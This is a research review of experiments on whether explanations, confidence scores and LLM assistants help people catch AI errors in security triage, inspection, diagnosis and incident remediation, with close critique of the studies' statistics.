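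### Arguments for one side or both

Palod and colleagues made answers as hard to check as they could. They gave 125 high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could follow but mostly not solve. Each person judged whether eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers were correct, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answer. The other four groups, also of 25, each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it.

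Their main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
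| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support the conclusion in their abstract that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. People who saw full traces made as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides. Compared with showing only the answer, adding the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, whereas persuasion alone would probably have raised both.

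False trust can also fall even when people accept more wrong answers. The one-sided argument lowered it from 47.3% to 43.9% because people accepted many more right answers as well as more wrong ones. For an operator, the column of wrong answers accepted is the safer guide. People accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided argument and the fewest with the two-sided arguments.

These differences may well be due to chance. Palod and colleagues describe the increase in false trust as significant but report no significance tests. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between the group shown the bare answer and the group shown two-sided arguments. The increase in right answers accepted by people shown full traces is about twice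 its standard error, so it is the best-supported effect.

Participants' sense of being helped was a poor guide to whether they judged answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer in 83.0% of cases and the trace in 56.5%, although a different model had written the argument after the answer was produced. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

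If two-sided arguments do help people catch errors, the reason may be the case against the answer. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign, none of which it had made. A reader who notices that the objections are all hypothetical has some evidence that the answer is right. In an operator's tool, the case against a backup job might mention a failed login outside the backup schedule, which the operator could look up. Two-sided arguments would then come close to letting the operator check every possible answer, but with twice as much text to read.

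### Plain steps or structured plans

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked whether the layout of a model's reasoning affects how well people find a mistake in it. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning on school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, using six formats. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some contained a single error planted by the researchers.

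| Format | People who preferred it | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

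Plain steps did best on both measures, while the format with a plan was the most popular but led people to the error only slightly more than half the time. Lim and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between preference and performance. The difference in preference is small, at 13 people against 11. The gap in locating errors is much larger, but each person looked for errors in each format only once, so each row covers at most 50 judgements, divided between sound and altered reasoning. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests.

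Structure itself may not make errors harder to find. People located errors almost as well in a series of smaller questions as in plain steps, but they also reported errors in about one in five correct traces. In a control room, these mistakes would matter as well as missed errors, because an operator who rejects a correct diagnosis loses the time it would have saved.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers could plant errors in the factual questions in only two of the formats, the smaller questions and the template, so the formats were not all tested on the same tasks. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats and could have spotted an altered number by comparing them, which an operator who gets only one version cannot do.

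### Making people think first

A tool can change when people see an explanation instead of changing the explanation itself. It may require a decision before it shows the AI's answer, or make people wait before they can respond. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and hope that people who have thought about the problem are less likely to adopt the first answer they read.

Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these measures. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so vendors who respond to customers' preferences will be under pressure to remove the measures.

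Making a decision before seeing an AI's advice is not enough to prevent people from accepting its errors. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), all participants decided before seeing a simulated AI's advice. Those who were medical doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. They still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

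In the example with the 20-minute diagnosis, the tool saves no time if the operator has to reach a verdict before seeing the tool's. Operators can't work this way for thousands of alerts a day, but it may be reasonable before somebody shuts down a production system.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose showing evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Fok and Weld count this format as a form of cognitive forcing, and like other forms, it takes effort and time. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, design guidance based on Fok and Weld's work, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

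### Matching the explanation to the operator's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the AI's explanations to each person's trust. Besides the doctors, they tested laypeople, who answered school science questions. Participants worked through 30 problems. After each one, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI gave an argument for its next recommendation. If it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. For ratings from 5 to 8, it gave no explanation.

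When people's trust was low, supporting arguments cut their rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, opposing arguments cut their acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Showing the arguments all the time worked less well, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

In a further test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive version raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% when trust was very low or very high. Both figures cover only problems on which the person and the AI at first disagreed. A forced 10-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance, even without an argument. Showing a message at low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

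The method depends on knowing how much the operator trusts the tool. Asking after every alert would be tiresome, and Srinivasan and Thomason had little success estimating trust from the interaction. Their best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas an analyst who dismisses an alert may never find out whether it was an attack.

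A deeper problem is that the tool responds to how much people trust the AI, whether or not that trust is deserved. Showing supporting arguments when trust was low helped here because the simulated AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, so people who rejected its advice were usually making a mistake. In a security centre where 99 of 100 flagged alerts are false, analysts are right to distrust a flag, and showing them more arguments for it whenever they doubt it would do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's real reliability as a next step, and I think any use of the method on alerts would require this.

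### Stated confidence

The shortest addition to an answer is an estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates with 184 people who solved logic puzzles with an AI's advice. Accuracy improved by 20% when the stated confidence matched how often the AI was right, but by only 2% when it did not, and the true effect in that case may have been zero. People followed wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence and rejected right advice when it expressed low confidence.

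Confidence scores helped people a good deal, even though they give no means of checking an answer. This is a problem for a strict reading of the verifiability argument, which holds that people need to establish whether an answer is right. That premise seems too strong, since a signal that is usually higher for right answers can help without that. Fok and Weld leave room for this when they recommend judging reliance by whether the person followed their own judgment or the model's answer, whichever was likelier to be right, and not by the outcome.

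Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. This was because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same score. Operators still need something besides the score to check in order to tell them apart.

The operator also can't see whether the score is calibrated, and a score that was calibrated on test data may be far off in use. Suppose that half the cases in the test data were attacks, and that 90% of those with a score of 0.9 really were. In a security centre where only 0.01% of alerts are attacks, and assuming that each kind of alert otherwise looks as it did in the test, the probability that an alert with this score is an attack is

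(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. An analyst who reads "90% confident" on such an alert is in the position of Fregosi and colleagues' participants with the badly matched scores. The vendor has to recalibrate the score on the centre's own alerts, and do so again when the mix of alerts changes.

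## Studies of people who handle alerts and inspections

Most experiments on explanations have used people who answer trivia or solve puzzles for a small payment. A few come closer to operators' work and had participants, some of them professionals, judge security alerts, diagnose anomalies or inspect products. The results conflict. Explanations made factory inspectors much more accurate, but people with security knowledge did no better with them and trusted the AI less. When these studies include a generative model, researchers usually use it only to word the explanation of another model's decision.

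### Lower trust and higher trust

*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 139 people with some knowledge of cybersecurity decided whether to block internet domains that might be malicious. Some of them saw explanations of the AI's decisions. The explanations did not improve performance, and people with knowledge of the field reported lower trust after using them. Overload is unlikely to be the reason, because the explanations did not make the task feel more demanding. Participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's cutoff made them doubt it.

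Suppose an analyst judges a domain mainly by who registered it and when, but the explanation cites the length of the name and the number of digits. The explanation shows the analyst that the AI didn't use the evidence they consider decisive, but it doesn't help them find out whether the AI is right anyway.

Although lower trust would be an improvement if the AI were often wrong, people probably became warier of its right and wrong verdicts alike. If they had lost trust mainly in the wrong ones, their decisions should have improved. Fluent text raises lay people's trust instead, but it doesn't help them catch errors either.

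Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, had thirty people diagnose anomalies with the help of an AI agent's recommendations, in one session with explanations and in another without. With explanations, people performed better and reported more trust, as well as more confidence in their answers.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups, whose agents had high, medium or low accuracy. The agent's accuracy affected people's performance and confidence but had no significant effect on their trust. This is at most weak evidence against premise 3, because with about ten people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was at least around 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The evidence that explanations raise trust is stronger, because each person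 took part in sessions with and without explanations, which made that comparison more sensitive.

### A drone study with another study's figures

Nguyen and colleagues tested a chat interface like those in many operators' tools. Their 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, though not necessarily with drones. Each audited the same 20 drone intrusion alerts. An XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, had classified 14 of them correctly. One group saw only the classifier's verdicts. Another had a dashboard with SHAP attributions and other explanations. The third could question the language model Llama 3.1, which ran the same explanation methods and summarised the results. The researchers chose alerts on which the classifier's confidence did not indicate whether it was correct, so that participants could not rely on the confidence score.

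The published results are almost identical to those of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The loan study also had one group with no explanations, one with a dashboard and one with a language-model chat.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, both studies | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
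| Relative AI reliance, both studies | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance, both studies | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy, drone alerts | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, loans | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The drone study reports 30 means and standard deviations for these measures and one other. Of these, 28 match the loan study exactly, as do all five test statistics, which is too many to be a coincidence. Only the mean accuracies with the dashboard and the chat differ.

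The test statistics also fit the loan study better. Both studies used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by their participants' ranks. Dividing its statistic, H, by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups. For agreement with the AI, H is 33.66. With the loan study's 306 participants, this share is 11%, about what that study's means and standard deviations imply. With the drone study's 57 participants, it is 60%, but that study's means and standard deviations imply only about 16%.

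Treating the drone study's 57 × 20 = 1,140 judgements as independent would also inflate H. But the standard deviations for agreement are between 0.11 and 0.17, which fits an analysis using one score per person. Single judgements either agree with the AI or don't, so their standard deviations would be above 0.3.

Whatever the cause, the drone study can't count as separate evidence. Its accuracy figures would otherwise be important, because they put the dashboard and chat groups slightly above the 0.70 they would have scored by always following the classifier. In the loan study, no group's average reached 0.70. The best was 0.67, for a simpler chat with scripted dialogue, and accuracy did not differ between groups by a statistically significant amount.

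The loan study suggests that a language-model chat can impair people's judgement. If every application required a yes or a no, the averages imply that people without explanations accepted about 76% of the AI's right recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones, while people with the chat accepted about 87% of the right ones and 93% of the wrong ones. Chat users also did worse than dashboard users on a test of their understanding of the features the AI used, and they took 62 minutes on average to complete the study, versus 22 minutes for people without explanations. Most participants had no background in machine learning, so experienced operators might question the chat more effectively.

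### Heatmaps for inspectors and radiologists

The best result for explanations comes from earlier work on non-generative models. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested every available worker on one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker inspected 200 images of products for defects such as missing components. They all saw a reference image of a faultless product and the AI's quality score, from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the AI located the defect.

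In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, also with or without heatmaps.

| | Inspectors, score only | Inspectors, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
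| Right AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

As premise 3 predicts, inspectors with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct verdicts and overruled more of its wrong ones, without taking longer. The main test compares one balanced accuracy score per inspector, so it does not treat the 9,600 judgements as independent.

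Most of the improvement came from inspectors following the AI more often when it was right. If the AI was right on 95% of the images, this would add 0.95 × 5.1 ≈ 4.8 percentage points to plain accuracy, while overruling more of its wrong verdicts would add 0.05 × 10.5 ≈ 0.5. Inspectors who saw only the score did considerably worse than the AI alone because they overruled it too often. Inspectors with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone.

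Heatmaps again raised radiologists' balanced accuracy, but they also made radiologists agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI alone found 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions. Radiologists found 90.4% whether or not they saw heatmaps, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A hospital might value this, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors.

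A more recent medical study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found that explanations made clinicians' decisions worse. According to HospiMedica's trade report on the study, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians did best when they saw the prediction alone. Showing users the explanation before they had formed their own view also made them rely more on the AI.

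### What security analysts want

Analysts' stated preferences depend on how researchers ask. In *Survey Perspective*, Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) showed analysts mock dashboards and asked which elements they valued. The analysts favoured confidence scores, links to known attackers and the contribution of each feature to the decision, and preferred charts to long text. The survey drew 236 responses, but generative AI wrote some of them, and the researchers had to identify and remove those by hand.

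*Too Much to Trust*, another study by Rastogi and colleagues, combined 248 survey responses with 24 interviews. Interviewees rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during live work. They wanted to see the suspicious sender or address, how it related to their organisation and past incidents, and what to do next. One called the graphical displays merely "OK". The survey and interview answers may both be sincere, since someone filling in a survey has time to appreciate a chart, but the interviews are probably a better guide to how analysts triage alerts.

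Little evidence supports the conclusion that analysts would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation is relevant. One analyst remarked that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time about 60% of the time, and that the team would learn from experience when it failed. This is reasonable for background information that is quick to check, but it would be dangerous for a verdict that closes an alert, because the team may never learn that the alert was real.

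*Too Much to Trust* also describes a pilot of CORTEX, a design that shows a short explanation first and more detail on request. Triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. But an analyst who trusts the model when its confidence is high and its answer is wrong also scores well on that measure.

Records of what analysts do are more informative than what they say they prefer. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. Most often (31%), the analysts wanted to understand a command. They were asking about the event under investigation rather than why a model had flagged it, which fits what the interviewees wanted.

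For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two researchers in a multinational company's security centre for six months. The researchers worked with 18 participants, mostly analysts and people from neighbouring security teams, to build tools on a small language model. One tool wrote search queries for logs. Analysts disliked the first version, which could not read the alert and filled its queries with generic or invented values. Analysts used the tool more after the researchers added a field for log data and supplied examples from the analysts' own work.

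This suggests that analysts can come to accept a tool because it fits their job, without any explanation of the model. But the study measured adoption, not whether analysts accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones, and a manager had told them to contribute examples. Hahn and colleagues also cite a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts seldom used a deployed explanation tool, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

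*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared ways for a security copilot, an assistant built on a language model, to explain its recommendations. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Their accuracy was 65% with a confidence display, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% with statements of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence display that opened into a written explanation.

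This ranking deserves little weight. Nobody worked without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the four formats helped. Rajhans doesn't report how often the recommendations were right, and the measure called "trust calibration" is a questionnaire score that doesn't compare trust with correctness. The published F statistic of 18.42 is also hard to explain. Each person judged only four alerts per format, and if those judgements varied independently, averages this far apart would give a value of about 3.

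### Why the results conflict

Differences in the AIs' accuracy probably explain part of the conflict. An inspector who blindly followed the Siemens AI would have reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so an explanation that merely increased reliance would have helped. In the loan study, blind reliance would have given 70%.

Some tests suggest that language models are closer to the factory AI when they classify security alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which used 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, GPT-5 classified 98% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96% correctly. On another set of 35 alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 89%. Newer models may well do better.

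But performance on a balanced test set can be misleading. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gave a language model each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and devices involved. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included a real attack. These figures put its accuracy between 67% and 77%, so an experiment with an AI that is right 70% of the time could be realistic. For 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected, the model closed every alert. An explanation can't help an analyst catch such an error if the alert never reaches the queue.

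Another likely reason that heatmaps helped inspectors, but not radiologists, overrule wrong verdicts is that inspectors could check the evidence more easily, which fits the verifiability argument. An inspector can compare a highlighted empty socket on a circuit board with the reference image in a second or two. A radiologist has no image of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion, so a highlighted shadow may remain just as ambiguous.

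*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) offers some further support. The tool it describes suggests which information to examine for an intrusion alert and shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of intrusion. It doesn't recommend an answer, so users have to judge the evidence themselves. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with the tool and took 24% less time. The improvement may have come from the tool's choice of information rather than from the evidence for and against. The tool also learned to make that choice from simulated analysts, who may work differently from real ones.

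Expertise seems to have no consistent effect on how people respond to explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marks on the image helped physicians without expertise in the task considerably more than they helped experts. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it couldn't show whether the marks would also have made non-experts accept mistakes. Siemens inspectors, who knew their task well, benefited greatly from heatmaps, while Roch and colleagues' participants became more sceptical. The difference may lie in whether the explanation uses the expert's own criteria. Inspectors look for a defect at a particular place on the board, which is what a heatmap shows, but a domain classifier may rely on different features from those a security analyst checks.

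Novices may gain more from an AI assistant as a whole. Ndichu and colleagues cite Microsoft's trial of its own Security Copilot, in which 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and 7% more accurately with the assistant. The trial tested the whole assistant, including its summaries, so the result is weak evidence about explanations in particular.

None of these experiments reproduced the pressure of a live queue. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes for 200 images, or 10.5 seconds each, and typically needed about five seconds. That was realistic for the factory, but it left time to look at a heatmap. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, analysts who use AI may review fewer cases, but each comes with dense supporting information that can become a bottleneck. The article reports on research by Singh and Mulgund, who conclude in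 *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that explanations shift mental work instead of removing it. They also describe cycles in which trust rises after visible successes and falls after errors, which a one-hour experiment would miss.

The outcome a study measures can also change its conclusion. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, explanations showed no benefit once the researchers counted lost revenue. The three analysts caught 49% of the frauds when they saw the model's score, but only 38% to 41% when they also saw a genuine explanation. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because they wrongly rejected fewer legitimate transactions, which made up most of the total.

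The explanations may not have caused this drop. The analysts saw them only in the last stage of the study, so fatigue or a growing habit of approving transactions could have had the same effect. The analysts also caught fewer frauds when the listed features were random or irrelevant.

These analysts also saw mainly transactions with middling risk scores, because the company's software automatically approved the 82.1% with low scores and rejected the 3.2% with high ones. An explanation of a middling score will usually list some features that suggest fraud and others that don't, which the analyst may already have noticed. Security centres that let a language model close the easy alerts will likewise show their analysts explanations mainly for the cases on which the model is least certain. Most experiments, however, have used a mixture of easy and hard cases.

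## Whether explanations improve remediation

Most of the experiments on inspectors and analysts ended once participants had judged whether something was wrong. Premise 4 is about the next stage, in which operators whose trust is better placed make better repairs. Companies have measured how much faster and more accurately people work with an assistant, but the explanation is only one of several things that change in these studies.

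### From diagnosis to repair

Most explanations address only whether an operator should accept or reject a diagnosis. The operator also has to choose a fix, carry it out, and confirm that the system has recovered.

Suppose an operator correctly accepts that the failed logins on host01 come from a backup job that uses a deleted account. The operator could restore the account, give the job a new one, or switch the job off. Restoring the account is probably quickest, but somebody may have deleted it for security reasons. Switching off the job would stop the backups as well as the alerts. The right choice depends on why the account was deleted and whether anybody needs the backups, and the log doesn't include either.

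Researchers can measure the result in several ways, each of which misses something:

| Outcome | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time to mitigation | Time from detection until the harm stops | A quick fix that doesn't last |
| Correctness of the fix | Whether the action removed the cause | Delay and side effects |
| Wrong fixes accepted | Share of the tool's wrong proposals that operators carry out | Right proposals that operators reject |
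| Recurrence | Whether the same fault returns within a set period | Faults that return later |

Time to mitigation is the most common measure, but bad repairs can score well on it. An analyst who deletes the same malicious program every day may have a short time to mitigation each time. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, studied attack alerts at a large internet company and found that about 40% had high recurrence rates. Some alerts recurred for more than seven days, which the researchers took as a sign that nobody had found or closed the attacker's way in.

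A tool's own record of success is also unreliable. The company's existing investigation tool, built on a language model, reported a high success rate. Li and colleagues audited its work by hand and found that the actual rate was 64.7%, mainly because the tool had written plausible reports that were factually wrong.

### ARGUS: a sound diagnosis and a doubtful fix

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a tool for engineers who run applications on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. When an alert fires, the tool looks up written procedures, similar past incidents and background files, and gives them to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model then queries the system's state, metrics, logs and message queues until it is ready to report. All its connections are read-only, so it can propose a fix but can't carry it out.

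The prompt requires the model to cite a numbered piece of evidence for each factual claim and to write "Unknown" where it has none. Ordinary software rejects a report that lacks the minimum evidence for its type of alert. For a program that keeps crashing, for example, the model must have retrieved the program's state and its logs. This check ensures that the model has retrieved relevant evidence, but not that its conclusion is correct.

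Each report carries a confidence label. In a prototype, the model stated its own confidence, which varied between runs of the same case and didn't match its accuracy. ARGUS now computes the label from R, the share of the model's queries that succeeded, and N, the number of background sources (procedures, past incidents and background files) that contributed:

| | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
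| No successful query | Very low | Low | Low |
| R below 0.6 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| R from 0.6 to below 1 | Medium | High | High |
| R = 1 | High | High | Very high |

To test ARGUS, Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test system, one at a time. ARGUS distinguished between three faults that raised the same alert: a nonexistent version of a program, a health check that always failed, and a command with an option the program didn't accept. Two raters then scored each report, and an on-call engineer settled disagreements and reviewed the rest.

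| | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the specific cause | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence supports every claim | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Fix can be carried out as written | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Senja and colleagues conclude that ARGUS is more reliable at diagnosing faults than at recommending fixes. The scores support this only weakly, because eight diagnoses and seven fixes fully met the standard, and each fault was tested only once. But both outright failures were fixes. One listed connection checks that were too general to carry out. In the other, ARGUS correctly diagnosed that a program's image was missing, but gave a command to look for it in Amazon's registry when the image came from Docker Hub. The engineer also marked down several items that both raters had passed, so people without operational experience may overlook such mistakes.

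The confidence label would not have helped anyone find the bad fixes. The published rule assigns "very high" to the seven cases in which every query succeeded, which include both failed fixes and both partly correct diagnoses. It assigns "high" to the three cases with failed queries, all of which had fully correct diagnoses and usable fixes. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate that the label measures how much the model managed to look up rather than whether it was right.

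Six on-call engineers at the company read a selection of the reports in interviews. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One would have fully trusted a report without the fixes, because "it would only be telling me what is happening, not what to do". Two found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One of them feared that high confidence early in an incident would send the team in the wrong direction.

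Doubting every fix is safer than accepting them all, but an engineer who does so may still fail to recognise the bad ones. The interviews can't show whether these engineers would have recognised bad fixes, because they were discussing reports rather than repairing anything.

A correct diagnosis can still miss the underlying cause, as it did in a real incident that one engineer described. ARGUS reported that the system couldn't fetch a program's image. A clean-up rule in Amazon's registry had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to Amazon's records, and its report didn't mention this limitation. An operator who uploaded the image again would have restored the service, but perhaps only until the rule deleted it again.

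### Diviner: faster mitigation in live operation

The largest reported improvement in live operation comes from Meta. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a lead agent forms hypotheses about an incident and sends other agents to test them. The system doesn't treat a failed query as evidence that a symptom is absent, and a separate agent checks the conclusion against the recorded evidence. Engineers choose the mitigation and carry it out themselves.

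When engineers had Diviner's help, incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%), and estimated engineering effort before mitigation was about 15% lower. Yet Diviner found the exact cause in only 45% of the investigations that Ghosh and colleagues could score, and a useful direction, such as the right subsystem, in 60%.

These figures can be compatible. Engineers often stop the harm before they know the cause, by reversing a recent change or sending traffic elsewhere, and knowing the right subsystem may be enough for that. But if Diviner saved time only in the 60% of incidents where it gave a useful direction, and all incidents otherwise took equally long, it would have had to cut the time for those incidents by about 87% (0.52 / 0.60). Time to mitigation includes coordination and recovery, which a diagnosis can't shorten much, so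 some of the difference probably has another cause.

Ghosh and colleagues did not assign incidents to Diviner at random in either of their analyses, so a selection effect could have influenced the results. They counted an incident as assisted if its record showed that somebody or something had started Diviner. In a fixed population of several thousand incidents, the median time for assisted incidents was about a third of the median for the others. The 52% comes from a separate analysis of groups defined by when a service's experts had written diagnostic procedures for Diviner.

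Incidents handled with Diviner could be shorter even if it has no effect, because engineers may use it more often on easy ones. For example, suppose that easy incidents take 30 minutes and hard ones 300, with or without Diviner. If 80% of assisted incidents are easy, they average 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 300 = 84 minutes. If only 40% of the others are easy, those average 192 minutes, so assisted incidents take 56% less time. A tenfold difference is realistic, since Ghosh and colleagues found that median mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold by cause. The comparison could also make Diviner look less effective than it is, if engineers turn to it mainly when they are stuck. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in adoption, types of incident, staffing and monitoring may have affected the comparison.

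Where experts hadn't prepared written procedures, assisted incidents were only about 0–10% faster. Ghosh and colleagues see this as consistent with expert knowledge being valuable to the agent, which seems plausible. But a team that writes down how to diagnose its own service may also get better at diagnosing it without an agent.

Meta's older system, DrP, suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require an explanation written by a language model. Engineers write their investigation steps as code, which runs automatically when an alert fires. Somani, Talwar and colleagues (2025) report in *DrP* that the system reduced the average time to resolve incidents by 20%, and by over 80% for some teams.

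### Trials of security assistants

Microsoft has run several randomized trials of its own products, which avoid bias from how incidents are selected for help. Ndichu and colleagues class the first, of Security Copilot, as vendor evidence, and the same caution applies to the others.

That first trial is also the most relevant to remediation. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave all participants the same security console and a random half of them the assistant as well. One task was to answer multiple-choice questions about how to respond to a simulated attack.

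| Response task | 147 professionals | 149 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the assistant (out of 5) | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| Score with the assistant | 2.97 | 3.87 |
| Time with the assistant, at equal accuracy | 26.3% longer | 19.2% shorter |

When choosing a response, novices did better with the assistant, but its only measurable effect on professionals was to slow them down. Edelman and colleagues attribute the delay to the 20 seconds or more the assistant took to open, which matters most in a short task. Today's assistants are far more capable, so the result may not hold for them. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, professionals scored 7% higher with the assistant and novices 35% higher.

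The same trial is a reason to distrust people's estimates of time saved. Novices who used the assistant thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but novices without it took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. The engineers who used ARGUS estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults, and half of the ten practitioners in Li and colleagues' study reported saving more than 10 minutes per case. Both groups may have overestimated too.

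Later trials tested tasks closer to remediation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) included troubleshooting sign-ins and devices. Across all tasks, administrators with the assistant were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an agent that proposes changes to the rules about who may log in to what. The 162 administrators had to find missing rules, merge overlapping ones, add new users and plan how to introduce a new rule. Those with the agent scored 48% higher and, at equal accuracy, needed 43% less time.

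Finding the missing rules was the hardest task. The agent raised the average score on it from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, but administrators who had its suggestions still did badly. The trial didn't measure over-reliance, so it is unclear how many of the remaining mistakes came from the agent.

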